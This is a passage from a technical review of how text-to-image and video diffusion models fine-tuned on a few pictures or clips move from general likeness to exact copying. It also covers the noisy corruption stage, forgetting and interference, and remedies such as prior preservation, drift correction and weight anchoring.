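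In the video experiments, eight vectors of 1,920 numbers were trained on single 49-frame clips, using CogVideoX-2b and 3,000 steps. The outputs reproduced the setting and the characteristic movement early in training. With a clip of a spinning top, for instance, the top was already spinning in every output while its shape still differed between seeds. A video model fine-tuned to learn a movement may therefore learn it well before it copies the clip.

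Each repeat has only a handful of examples and no measured ratio. The repeats make it unlikely that the order is specific to Stable Diffusion 2.1 or to trained vectors, but the 21.4-fold and 10.6-fold gaps apply only to the original set-up.

### How the trained vectors change

During abstraction, the vectors act much like a caption for the training picture, although they never receive any text. Saglietti and colleagues tested this with twelve captions describing faces. For each caption, they generated 100 pictures from different seeds, trained the vectors on one of them and set 50 other seeds aside. They used each of those 50 seeds twice, once with the caption and once with the vectors, and compared the results. Around step 100, the two pictures from the same seed often had the same pose, framing and colours. For about 20 per cent of the seeds, the picture made with the vectors was closer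 to the captioned picture from the same seed than to any of the other 49, against 2 per cent by chance. The match disappeared during locking, because by then the seed no longer affected the output.

The network also changes how it uses the vectors. Early in training, how strongly a region of the image draws on a given vector depends mainly on what the region contains. When locking begins, it depends more and more on where the region is. A given vector therefore comes to act on the same part of the frame whatever image the network is processing, which is necessary for fixing a picture's layout.

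The vectors also grew, from an average length of 0.32 to between 29 and 38 over 5,000 steps. For one picture, Saglietti and colleagues held the length constant and trained only the directions. At a length of 8, the vectors captured the person's identity within 100 steps and then stayed in the abstraction regime for 10,000. At a length of 17, they locked by step 1,000. Halving the length of fully trained vectors restored the variety between seeds but made the person's identity less stable. Stretching early vectors to their final length did not produce a copy, and the outputs lost the content they had. Exact recall therefore needs vectors that are long and point in the right directions. A cap on length might keep a model in the abstraction regime more dependably than a limit on steps, but one picture is too little evidence to rely on.

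### Why general features come first

Saglietti and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of this order. It describes a picture by a long list of yes-or-no features φ, which range from "contains a face" to "has this pose at this place in the frame". Training gives each feature a weight, collected in u, and multiplies the base model's probability p_0 for each picture accordingly:

p_u(x) = p_0(x) exp(u · φ(x)) / Z(u)

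Z(u) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the weights are zero, the model generates what it always did. Training then raises the weight of each feature that the target has and the outputs lack, at a rate proportional to the shortfall:

du/dτ = η [φ(x*) − average of φ over the outputs]

Here x* is the target, τ is training time and η is the learning rate. If a feature already appears in the outputs with probability p, a small increase in its weight raises p in proportion to p(1 − p).

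A general feature might have p = 0.3 and a very specific one p = 0.001. Then p(1 − p) is 0.21 for the general feature and about 0.001 for the specific one, so the general feature is about 210 times as responsive to a change in its weight. If both weights rise by 0.1, the general feature goes from 30 to about 32 per cent of outputs, while the specific one goes from 0.1 to about 0.11 per cent.

The difference in learning time is much smaller than 210, because a rare feature becomes more responsive as it spreads. For a single feature that the target has, the two rules combine to give

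dp/dτ = η p (1 − p)²

With time measured in units of 1/η, a feature that starts at 0.3 takes 1.4 units to reach half of the outputs, while one that starts at 0.001 takes 7.9, about 5.6 times as long. The gap widens when features occur together. Raising the weight of "face" also makes eyes, skin and hair more likely, so these general features reinforce one another, whereas little else reinforces the exact position of a strand of hair.

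Saglietti and colleagues claim only that responsive general features can produce an abstraction regime, not that they cause the one in Stable Diffusion. They do not claim that cross-attention reweights pictures in this way, and their equations assume a different weighting of noise levels from the one in their experiments. They also can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of language. Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures, and captions mention faces and dogs far more often than the position of a strand of hair. A base model trained without text might learn things in a different order.

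### Pictures unlike the base model's data

The model implies that abstraction needs general features for the base model to build on. Saglietti and colleagues therefore tried 24 pictures of six kinds, four of each kind, all very unlike ordinary photographs. They also measured the outputs' distance to another picture of the same kind as the target, to check whether the outputs were approaching the target itself or only its kind.

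| Kind of picture | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Random coloured shapes | Palette and rough layout first, exact arrangement later |
| Photographs cut up and shuffled | The same |
| Inkblots | Some inkblot almost at once, then the particular one, with little in between |
| QR codes | Reproduced; probably the type first |
| Cellular automata (grids of cells generated by a fixed rule) | Reproduced; probably the type first |
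| Photographs with every other square painted red | Not reproduced within 5,000 steps |

When red squares covered parts of the photographs, the outputs tended to recover the photograph underneath and lose the squares, so the base model's earlier training on ordinary pictures made exact copying harder. The results for QR codes and automata are uncertain because DINOv2 hardly distinguishes one QR code from another, so it cannot show whether the outputs were getting closer to the right one.

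Fine-tuning on diagrams, scans or medical images may not produce a long abstraction regime, the stage at which outputs resemble the target without copying it. With inkblots, there was almost no such stage. Four pictures of each kind are too few to predict what will happen with a new type of image.

### Editing, recognition and retrieval

Saglietti and colleagues also tested the vectors on model-generated faces for three uses besides reproducing the picture. In all three, the vectors worked best early, during abstraction, and got worse later, during locking.

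To test editing, they took ten faces and made two altered versions of each, with a new pose, expression, accessory or background. They added heavy noise to the altered picture (level 800 of 1,000) and let the model remove it with the vectors for the original face attached. Vectors from early in training usually left the alteration in place. By training step 800, 80 per cent of the outputs were closer to the original picture than to the altered one, and by step 5,000, 93 per cent were. Without the vectors, the outputs did not drift towards the original, so the base model was not causing the shift. With milder noise, late vectors still destroyed the edit but did not restore the original cleanly, leaving outputs far from both pictures.

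In the recognition test, Saglietti and colleagues checked whether vectors trained on one picture of a person could identify that person in new ones. For each of 300 new pictures, they found which of 30 people's vectors gave the lowest denoising error. The vectors identified the right person in 77 per cent of the pictures at step 25 and 74 per cent at step 200, but in only 12 per cent at step 5,000. Guessing would give 3.3 per cent, and a detailed caption of each person gave 19.3 per cent. At step 5,000, one person's vectors gave the lowest error for 199 of the 300 pictures.

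Retrieval by text declined less. This test compared the average of each person's eight vectors with written descriptions, although the vectors had never been trained on text. A detailed description picked out the right person among 30 in 80 to 87 per cent of cases during abstraction, and in 63 per cent at step 5,000. The right person's advantage in similarity over the wrong people fell further, by about half.

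This matters for personalisation, because the vectors were most useful while the outputs still varied, and further training improved only the accuracy of the copy. But Saglietti and colleagues tested only one way of storing a picture, and they note that another training objective might weaken or avoid the conflict. Their tests also all involve the training subject, so they don't measure what happens to unrelated prompts.

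### A noisy stage when the whole network trains

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a less orderly progression when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth on one, two or six images. Their paper, *Exploring Diffusion Models' Corruption Stage in Few-Shot Fine-tuning*, is separate from the extraction study by Wu, Zhang and Wu. It tracks the average DINO similarity between the outputs and the training images. Similarity rose quickly at first, then fell as noisy patterns spread across the outputs, a period the paper calls the corruption stage. With more training the noise cleared and similarity rose again, until the model could generate only its training images.

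More training images made the corruption start later and do less damage. But when Wu and colleagues increased the number of steps in proportion to the number of images, training for 250 steps per image at batch size 1, larger sets generally led to more corruption because the total number of steps was higher.

Other users of DreamBooth have seen similar damage. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) reports colour artefacts after excessive training. A page on the experiment-tracking site Weights & Biases, quoting the software company Hugging Face, says noisy outputs are a likely sign of overfitting. It suggests fewer training steps or a lower learning rate and, if the noise persists, a different sampler or about 100 denoising steps. This advice is second-hand, but if more careful sampling does remove some of the noise, then errors that build up during image generation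 cause part of the problem.

### Where the noise could come from

Wu and colleagues explain corruption through an error term, which they derive for a single training image x'. Write a for α_t², the noise-schedule value, so that the noise in the mixture x_t has variance 1 − a. Now suppose the fine-tuned model behaves as if clean images were scattered around x' in a bell curve with standard deviation σ_1. This σ_1 describes the model and is unrelated to the noise strength σ_t. Under this assumption:

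- the mixture x_t has mean √a x' and variance aσ_1² + 1 − a;
- the covariance between the clean image and the mixture is √a σ_1².

For bell curves, the best estimate of one quantity from another is its mean plus the covariance divided by the variance, times the deviation observed. The model's estimate of the clean image is therefore

x̂_0 = x' + δ, where δ = [√a σ_1² / (aσ_1² + 1 − a)] (x_t − √a x')

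The last bracket holds everything in the mixture apart from the training image, including any errors left by earlier denoising steps. The fraction in front determines how much of this ends up in the estimate. If σ_1 is zero, the fraction is zero and the model always returns x'. If σ_1 is very large, the estimate approaches x_t/√a, which is the noisy mixture made brighter, with all its noise.

A base model avoids the problem because it has learned a vast number of images. Whatever the mixture looks like, some plausible picture fits it closely, so there is little left to count as error. Fine-tuning on one picture removes these alternatives. In this account, corruption appears when the model has already narrowed to its training images but σ_1 is still large, and it clears when σ_1 falls.

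The size of the effect follows from squaring the fraction. With a = 0.28 and σ_1 = 4.8, σ_1² is 23.04, and the fraction is

(0.529 × 23.04) / (0.28 × 23.04 + 0.72) = 12.19 / 7.17 = 1.70

Squared error is multiplied by 1.70², or about 2.9. With σ_1 = 0.5 the fraction is 0.132 / 0.79 = 0.167, and squared error is multiplied by about 0.03. The same calculation at other noise levels gives:

| Noise level of 1,000 | Value of a | Multiplier at σ_1 = 4.8 | Multiplier at σ_1 = 0.5 |
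|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.895 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| about 500 | 0.28 | 2.9 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |

The values of a come from Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, as given in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

The first row differs from a figure that Wu and colleagues report. They mixed a training image with noise at level 100, added an extra patch of noise to one small region and had two models denoise it. The base model removed the patch, but a model fine-tuned on one image for 1,000 steps, with an estimated σ_1 of 4.8, left it clearly visible. Wu and colleagues calculate that the squared size of the added noise grows by a factor of 2.65, but their formula gives 1.1 with the usual schedule. Even an infinite σ_1 could not raise the factor above 1/a, or 1.12 at this noise level. A factor of 2.65 would need a noise level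 near 470.

The explanation still holds in a weaker form after this correction. At level 100 the fine-tuned model only has to fail to remove the patch, not amplify it, and a factor of 1.1 leaves the patch almost unchanged. Few denoising steps remain to remove it. The last column of the table also suggests that recovery should be uneven. When σ_1 has dropped to 0.5, errors at medium and high noise have nearly vanished, but half of the squared error at low noise remains.

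Wu and colleagues support their account with another test, in which they gave the models a blank input at level 100. The base model left it nearly blank, while the fine-tuned model turned it into one of its training images. This fits the idea that the fine-tuned model can produce few different pictures. The test is weaker evidence for the formula, because they could not observe σ_1 directly. They estimated it from the model's own predictions and averaged it over noise levels. The fall in σ_1 during training therefore describes the recovery more than it explains it.

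Corruption and copied layouts may arise at different noise levels. *T-LoRA* (2025) fine-tuned the image model SDXL with LoRA adapters on separate ranges of noise levels, and attributes copied backgrounds and inflexible outputs to training at the noisiest levels. AIRI, one of the institutions behind that work, adds that the same levels are crucial for the subject's shape and proportions. This is plausible, since a sampler settles a picture's layout in its earliest, noisiest steps and the fine texture in its last ones. A model could therefore have copied a photograph's pose and background while its outputs are still grainy.

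### Training with random weights

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. They give every chosen weight a mean, which starts at its value in the base model, and a standard deviation, which starts at 0.01. Each training step draws a random value for the weight from this distribution:

θ = μ + s z, with z drawn from a standard bell curve

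The step then computes the usual denoising loss and adjusts both μ and s. Because the weights keep shifting slightly, the model cannot fit a few pictures exactly and has to learn a somewhat broader range of images. An optional penalty, with strength λ, keeps the distributions close to the base model. Wu and colleagues set λ to zero by default and found that raising it increased diversity but reduced likeness. After training they keep only the means, so generating an image takes no more computation than before.

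The method was tested on 30 objects with four to six photographs each and on 30 people with five photographs each, with five seeds per experiment. Each fine-tuned model generated 100 images from 25 prompts. The DINO columns show likeness to the training images. The diversity columns show the average LPIPS distance between outputs, so higher values mean more varied images.

| Method and subject | DINO before | DINO after | Diversity before | Diversity after |
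|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, objects | 0.614 | 0.633 | 0.611 | 0.640 |
| LoRA, objects | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.650 | 0.678 |
| DreamBooth, people | 0.642 | 0.696 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
| LoRA, people | 0.602 | 0.604 | 0.644 | 0.688 |

Most of these gains are larger than the variation between seeds, but likeness for LoRA on people and diversity for DreamBooth on people hardly changed. Agreement with the prompt and an automatic measure of image quality rose in all four cases. In a study with 101 participants, 71 per cent preferred the quality of typical DreamBooth images made with the remedy, and 49.5 per cent preferred those images for likeness to the subject.

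For an average DreamBooth object, the method raised memory use during training from 26.6 to 31.2 gigabytes and training time from 933 to 1,107 seconds. Randomising only the normalisation layers, about 0.02 per cent of the parameters, needed no extra memory and gave an even higher DINO score of 0.650. In short runs, the method can reduce likeness. It did so slightly at 100 steps per image, because the model had not yet learned the subject and the randomness slowed its learning further. If the initial standard deviation is too large, training collapses.

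These results support using the method against noisy outputs, but do not show whether it prevents memorisation. Wu and colleagues did not report SSCD scores or count near-exact copies, and a higher DINO score can come from a better likeness, less noise or more copying. The greater diversity suggests that the outputs did not all converge on the training pictures, but a few copies among 100 varied images would barely change the average.

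### Why only one study found corruption

Saglietti and colleagues do not report a noisy stage between abstraction and locking, although they followed training all the way to exact copies. The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Saglietti and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| What trains | Eight vectors, with the network frozen | The whole denoising network |
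| Noisy examples per step | Eight, all of one image | One |
| Caption in training | Empty | A rare word and an ordinary one |

The most natural explanation is that a frozen network keeps its general ability to remove noise. Trained vectors can steer it towards a picture but cannot damage the weights that remove noise, whereas DreamBooth can. No source has tested this, and the evidence from adapters is mixed. Wu and colleagues list LoRA among the methods that suffer from corruption. The rank-1 adapter of Saglietti and colleagues also changed how the network behaves, but it went from abstraction to locking without visible noise. That result comes from a single picture and a very small adapter.

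Batch size is another possible reason, also untested. Averaging eight noisy versions of the picture makes each update steadier than using one, and steadier updates might move the model past the stage where it has narrowed to its training images but still leaves noise behind. The version of Stable Diffusion is a less likely cause. Wu and colleagues' remedy raised the quality score on version 2.0 from 0.875 to 0.925, a larger gain than on version 1.5, which suggests that the newer model also had corruption to remove.

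Saglietti and colleagues saved only about 20 checkpoints per run, so they could also have missed a short noisy stage. Their check for failed images might not have caught it either. In the editing test, they measured sharpness by how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and grain raises that figure as fine detail does. Fine-tuning one base model on the same picture by both methods, with the same batch size and closely spaced checkpoints, would settle most of these questions.

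Until someone does so, anyone training a whole network on a few pictures should be prepared for the noisy stage and should not assume that more training will fix it without harm. In Wu and colleagues' runs, the noise cleared as the model approached exact copying.

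## What the fine-tuned model can still generate

A model that reproduces its training photograph on every seed may still draw an ordinary beach, but fine-tuning can harm general ability in three ways. It can cause interference, where the memorised item appears in outputs for other prompts, such as pieces of the photograph in every beach. It can cause forgetting, where the model gets worse at things unrelated to the item, such as telling a drill from a vacuum cleaner. It can also reduce variety, so that different seeds give nearly the same picture for a prompt that used to produce varied ones.

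### Three groups of prompts

The base-model control used to detect copying can also separate these losses, if it covers three groups of prompts. For a model fine-tuned on one photograph of a penguin on coastal rocks, a small test might look like this:

| Group | Example prompt | Healthy result | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training caption | The full description of the photograph | A copy if the aim is recall, otherwise a new picture | A copy nobody wanted |
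| Partly related | "A lone penguin" | Different penguins in different places | The stored pose and rocks |
| Unrelated | "A red bicycle in a street" | Much what the base model would draw | Rocks, odd colours or no bicycle |

Caption agreement is the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of an output and its prompt. It falls when the model stops following prompts, but it can stay high despite interference, because the stored photograph also matches a prompt like "a lone penguin". For partly related prompts, the evaluator also needs to compare how similar the fine-tuned model's outputs and the base model's outputs are to the training photograph.

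In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) measured diversity by the average LPIPS distance between outputs, using 100 prompts with 100 images each. A drop in this distance means the outputs have become less varied, but a rise is not always an improvement, since random noise also makes images differ.

Laria and colleagues measured drift by using FID to compare the fine-tuned model's outputs with the base model's, rather than with real photographs as is usual. They used 1,000 images for each of 19 prompts. As a control, they compared two sets of images from the unchanged base model, made with different seeds. The control had an average FID of 31.3, so an FID of 30 in this comparison is not evidence of damage. After DreamBooth fine-tuning, the average was 46.0. The kernel inception distance (KID), a related measure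 without FID's upward bias on small samples, showed a clearer difference, with 0.01 for the control and 1.41 after DreamBooth.

The most direct test is to give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompt and seed, then compare the two pictures. Laria and colleagues did this with CLIP image vectors for 10,000 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion. An unchanged model would score 1 every time. After DreamBooth, almost every prompt gave a somewhat different picture, and some pictures no longer matched their prompts. But this test measures any change, and a different car is not necessarily a worse picture for the prompt "a car". The scores shifted by similar amounts after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and Laria and colleagues count that shift as forgetting too.

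A measured distance from the base model also needs a reference point for comparison. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues, 2026) provides one for Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates both text and images but is not a diffusion model. Adapters trained only on text moved its images by about 0.0018 on the paper's measure. An adapter trained on an anime style, which visibly changed the images, moved them by 0.0187, about ten times as far. The researchers also chose training material that the base model handled badly. Training on material the model already handles well hardly has to change the weights, so finding no forgetting afterwards means little.

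### Storing one picture or clip

Guo and colleagues want exact recall, so their compression experiments fit a model much more closely to its training item than most users would. They have a vision-language model write a detailed caption for the picture or clip, then train an adapter on that one item and its caption. For the photograph described in the opening section, longer training and higher adapter rank both improved the reconstruction. For an 81-frame clip, they trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan for 700 steps at batch size 32.

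Guo and colleagues tested the version that stores the adapter as a single vector at lengths from 32,768 to 262,144 numbers, and longer vectors gave better reconstructions. Raising the rank without lengthening the vector made reconstructions worse. Doubling the rank doubles the number of adapter entries the vector must determine, and Guo and colleagues suggest that a vector of fixed size cannot preserve these denser updates. Rank is therefore a poor guide to capacity when adapter entries share parameters.

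The reconstructed clips did well on measures of how realistic and similar they look, but less well on pixel accuracy. Written text in a clip sometimes came out wrong. Part of the result also depends on the sampler. Under flow matching, the sampler can stop at noise level τ and jump straight to the predicted clean clip:

x̂ = x_τ − τ v(x_τ, τ)

On seven test clips, stopping the denoising early and jumping to the predicted clean clip raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, by about 1.5 decibels, but the clips looked less realistic. Pixel accuracy is best when the jump starts from an intermediate noise level, because errors build up over many denoising steps and predictions made at very high noise are poor.

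A second technique stores extra information about the clip. At each denoising step, the encoder draws many random candidates, picks one that leads towards the clip and records its number. A choice among 2^18 candidates takes 18 bits, so 100 steps add only 225 bytes but improve quality substantially. With thousands of steps, this search compressed clips even more efficiently on the base model without an adapter. As with trained vectors, recovering a clip this way does not show that the model had memorised it.

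Training the model to store a clip takes about 18 minutes per frame on eight A100 graphics processors, or roughly a day for 81 frames. Regenerating the clip takes 2.5 seconds per frame on one A100.

### When the stored item turns up elsewhere

After Guo and colleagues had stored a single picture in Qwen-Image, the model still generated a good image from an unrelated prompt, but its results were worse with partly related prompts. For example, the researchers trained it on a penguin photograph with a long caption and then prompted it with only "A lone penguin". The longer they had trained the model, the more its outputs resembled the photograph.

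When Guo and colleagues changed "neon yellow" to "blue" in the caption of a photograph of brightly coloured baseball caps, the edited picture generally improved with more training steps. This seems to conflict with the decline in editing that Saglietti and colleagues found during locking. The captions may explain the difference, since Saglietti and colleagues trained without one, whereas Guo and colleagues changed a small part of a caption that the model had learned in detail. Not every unwanted change comes from the stored item. When Guo and colleagues changed a woman's hair from blonde to black, her face could also change to look Asian, which they attribute to bias in the base model's training data.

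Memorisation impaired video generation more. After the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan had memorised a clip, a prompt that named the clip's main objects could make the model reproduce it. Videos generated from less closely related prompts still had the clip's colours, motion or background. Someone who stores a clip of a dog shaking off water might therefore see similar movements in generated videos of other animals.

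Guo and colleagues report that larger models keep their general ability for longer during fine-tuning. Qwen-Image often needed more than 500 steps on its training image before this ability visibly declined, while smaller or weaker models lost it quickly. But their main example of a model that lost it quickly is the larger version of Wan, which has 14 billion parameters to Qwen-Image's 20 billion and generates video instead of images. The difference could therefore come from model size or from the type of output. All of this evidence consists of example outputs without scores, so the 500-step figure is a rough observation and does not establish a safe limit.

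Stored items can also interfere with each other. Guo and colleagues trained one adapter on ten pictures that formed five related pairs, and the reconstructions blended together. Reconstructions of ten unrelated pictures were much cleaner. If two pictures both have "penguin" in their captions, the same word has to lead to both, so separate adapters are a sensible choice for similar subjects.

### Forgetting after five photographs

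To test for forgetting, Laria and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion separately on each of ten subjects, using about five photographs per subject. They used DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, which trains only part of the cross-attention layers and a new word for the subject.

They then used each model as a classifier. The procedure adds noise to a labelled photograph and has the model predict the noise under each possible label. The label with the lowest error wins. In symbols, the probability of label c_i for a picture x is

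p(c_i | x) = exp(−E_i) / Σ_j exp(−E_j), where E_i = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c_i)‖²

Classification tests whether the model still matches words to the right things, without anyone having to judge generated pictures. On CIFAR-10's ten classes, average accuracy fell from 81.6 per cent in the base model to 75.9 per cent after DreamBooth fine-tuning. On pictures of food, it fell from 71.1 to 65.5 per cent. Some classes had much larger losses, though a few improved. The worst-hit class of flower lost 64 percentage points, and the fine-tuned models mistook vacuum cleaners for microwaves, drills or laptops.

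Fine-tuning a model on a lighthouse or a bicycle also changed the cars it generated, often giving them other colours. Laria and colleagues compared the colours in two sets of pictures by measuring how far one colour distribution has to move to match the other. This distance was 0.11 for the control and 0.56 for DreamBooth. The background colour of the training photographs affected even pictures of unrelated things, so someone who photographs a product against a green wall may get greener pictures of other subjects too.

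Images drifted more for prompts close to the subject than for distant ones, so fine-tuning on one cat changes images of other cats more than images of mountains. Interference would produce this pattern, but the test measures only distance from the base model, so it cannot show whether the other cats came to look like the training cat. In the same-seed comparison, DreamBooth caused similar shifts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 and Sana, so the problem is not specific to older models.

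### Video models that stop moving

Fine-tuning can make a video model lose its ability to generate motion. In *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted CogVideoX-5B to make a video of any subject from one reference picture. They trained a rank-128 adapter for 4,000 steps, mainly on 200,000 pairs of still pictures, each pair showing one subject, at batch size 256.

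Training on still pictures alone almost eliminated motion from the generated clips. In a test of 120 clips, only 0.84 per cent, about one clip, had substantial movement, a measure called dynamic degree. This rose to 69.64 per cent when a random 20 per cent of the updates used ordinary videos instead, at batch size 32 and from a pool of only 4,000 videos. The test did not include the base model, but Kim, Zhang and colleagues report separately that mixed training preserved the base model's amount of motion.

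The smoothness score does not reveal the collapse in movement, because a still picture is perfectly smooth. The nearly frozen clips scored 99.60, against 98.45 after mixed training. Training on pictures first and videos afterwards restored the movement, with a dynamic degree of 81.51, but it caused severe artefacts and the model lost the subject's identity. Mixing pictures and videos is better than trying to repair the motion later, but it requires a lot of computation. A video update takes about 169 times as much computation as a picture update, so videos account for nearly all of the computation even at a 20 per cent share.

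Training on too few pictures made the output less varied. With 2,000 pairs instead of 200,000, the model more often repeated a rigid copy of the reference subject from frame to frame. A score for this repetition rose from 36.3 to 45.3, while a score for varied movement fell from 63.8 to 54.7. The two scores add up to about 100, so they are effectively one measurement.

Learning clips in sequence causes another kind of forgetting. In *VidCLearn*, Zanchetta, Papa and colleagues (2025) trained Tune-A-Video, a video model built on Stable Diffusion, on 90 captioned clips, one at a time, with 500 steps per clip. When they then prompted it for a man driving a golf cart on a golf course, the model returned something very like the last clip it had learned. Caption agreement across the test prompts fell from 32.1 after five clips to 26.7 after 90. The newest clip both displaces earlier ones (forgetting)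 and appears in outputs for other prompts (interference).

### What a removable adapter protects

Detaching an adapter undoes all three losses, but they return when it is reattached. Guo and colleagues found that the stored clip affected other prompts even though the base weights had not changed. A service that needs both exact recall and general ability can attach the adapter only for prompts about the adapter's subject and use the base model for the rest. After full fine-tuning, the same arrangement needs two complete models.

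Continuing to train one adapter on new material reduces this protection. Colasurdo and colleagues found no measurable loss of general ability in Janus-Pro after one run, even when the adapter had learned a good deal of Welsh. They then trained the same adapter on anime pictures. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.6 to 4,634 on Welsh and from 12.2 to 230 on ordinary English. When the first run had been on medical texts instead, perplexity on English rose to 1,950. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth reduced the damage sevenfold but did not prevent it.

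A third run, on medical texts, brought English back to 12.1, but Welsh recovered only to 40.8, almost exactly where the base model had started, so the newly learned Welsh had been lost. Janus-Pro produces text and images through separate outputs, so a text-to-image diffusion model cannot fail in quite this way. But the golf-cart result shows that diffusion models also have trouble with sequential training, so starting each new adapter from the untouched base model is safer.

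Textual inversion avoids forgetting earlier subjects because it learns a separate embedding vector for each new one. Guo and Jin (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, taught SDXL six subjects in sequence. With textual inversion, forgetting of the earlier subjects was zero. At the end of the sequence, its pictures matched their subjects slightly less well than DreamBooth's, scoring 71.1 against 73.2.

### Prior preservation

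DreamBooth has its own remedy, the prior-preservation loss. Before training, the base model generates 100 to 200 pictures of the subject's general class, such as dogs. Training then mixes these with the user's photographs. As Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Preserve and Personalize*, write it, the loss is

L = E [ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c_subject, t)‖² + λ ‖ε′ − ε_θ(x′_t, c_class, t)‖² ]

The first term trains the model to generate the particular dog from a caption containing the rare word. The second uses the generated dogs x′, with their own noise ε′ and an ordinary caption such as "a photo of a dog". The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Without the second term, the model tends to gradually associate the word "dog" with the one dog in the photographs, and its outputs lose variety.

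Laria and colleagues measured how much the generated pictures help:

| Class pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Colour drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 76.1% | 0.64 |
| 200 | 75.9% | 0.56 |
| 2,000 | 77.1% | 0.51 |

The base model scored 81.6 per cent. Fifty pictures gave most of the benefit, but even 2,000 left a gap of 4.5 points from the base model's score. The DreamBooth losses reported above occurred with this remedy in use.

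*Preserve and Personalize* argues that the loss protects only the chosen class. For a prompt like "my dog in the snow", the loss helps preserve dogs but gives no guarantee for snow. In a toy experiment, a small diffusion model trained on five clusters of points then learned a sixth. Replaying one of the original five partly preserved that cluster, but the other four collapsed towards the new data. The accuracy figures for Stable Diffusion are less severe. Most CIFAR-10 classes have nothing to do with the subjects but still benefited from the replay, so some protection, though incomplete, does extend beyond the chosen class.

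Another weakness is that the generated dogs are themselves a small training set with one shared caption. By the calculation in the opening section, a model trained to the exact optimum for that caption can generate only those dogs. Long training could therefore preserve a few hundred particular dogs instead of the base model's full range of dogs.

### Anchoring the outputs

Laria and colleagues change one part of the loss to avoid this. Their drift correction keeps the class pictures but replaces the random noise ε′ with the base model's own prediction:

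λ ‖ε_θ*(x′_t, c_class, t) − ε_θ(x′_t, c_class, t)‖

Here θ* stands for the frozen base weights. The two predictions are identical at the start of training, so this term starts at zero and grows only if the model drifts. It is lowest when the model behaves like the base model, not when it copies the class pictures. In the table below, the figures in brackets are the percentage points lost by the worst-hit class.

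| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Food accuracy | KID | Colour drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 81.6% | 71.1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| DreamBooth | 75.9% (32) | 65.5% (56) | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| DreamBooth with drift correction | 81.0% (14) | 69.1% (44) | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Custom Diffusion | 80.0% (17) | 65.3% (56) | 1.40 | 0.52 |
| Custom Diffusion with drift correction | 82.4% (9) | 69.2% (44) | 0.42 | 0.30 |

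Average accuracy returned to within one point of the base model's on five of the seven datasets and within about two on the others. Likeness to the subject hardly changed. With DreamBooth, caption agreement on prompts about the subject fell from 0.790 to 0.780. In a user study, 24 participants judged the corrected model's picture closer to the base model's in 66 per cent of comparisons. Individual classes can still lose more than 40 points, so anyone who depends on a particular kind of picture should test it directly.

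FID alone would have been misleading. With drift correction, DreamBooth's FID was 29.1, better than the control's 31.3, although KID and colour drift both showed that the outputs had changed.

Anchoring a model to a reference model cannot preserve abilities the reference model lacks. When Colasurdo and colleagues also kept Janus-Pro's text predictions close to the base model's during the anime run, the damage to general English disappeared and the model learned the style just as well. But it still lost the Welsh it had learned earlier, because the base model had almost no ability in Welsh.

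### Anchoring the weights

A simpler penalty discourages the weights from moving at all. *Preserve and Personalize* drops the class pictures and trains with

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c_subject, t)‖² + λ Σ_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The sum runs over the weights, and θ*_i is each weight's value in the base model. The argument is that if the network's predictions change smoothly with its weights, a small change in the weights can only change what the model generates by a limited amount. This does not determine a good value for λ. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the relevant constant was estimated at about 184, but DreamBooth training used 500, and the best value varies between subjects. If λ is too high, the model follows prompts but misses details of the subject. If it is too low, the model may imitate the training pictures or produce artefacts.

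The method did well in tests on 30 subjects with up to six photographs each. Training took 1,000 steps at batch size 1. A comparison at two learning rates makes the source of the gains less clear, though:

| Training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Learning rate | DINO likeness | Caption agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.000005 | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| DreamBooth | 0.000002 | 0.571 | 0.310 |
| Weight anchor | 0.000002 | 0.639 | 0.298 |

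Compared with DreamBooth's usual setting, the anchor improves both likeness and caption agreement. But lowering DreamBooth's learning rate, without any anchor, improves caption agreement even more. At equal learning rates, the anchor gives a better likeness and somewhat worse caption agreement. This is surprising for a penalty meant to restrain the model. It may be partly because the anchored version no longer trains on class pictures. Skipping the generation of those pictures also cut total training time by more than half.

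Every scored image came from a prompt about the subject, so the results do not show how well the model still generates anything else. The direct evidence that it keeps its general ability is the toy experiment and a finding that a larger λ kept the model's noise predictions closer to the base model's. A classification test like the one by Laria and colleagues would provide the missing evidence.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) refines the penalty by multiplying each squared change by an estimate of how much that weight matters to earlier tasks. Calculating this for a base model's general ability requires its original training data, which few users have. For subjects learned in sequence, the earlier subjects can supply the estimate. Guo and Jin compared it with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which matches the previous model's outputs. They measured forgetting of subject j after t subjects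 as

F_j = max_{i<t} (A_{i,j} − A_{t,j})

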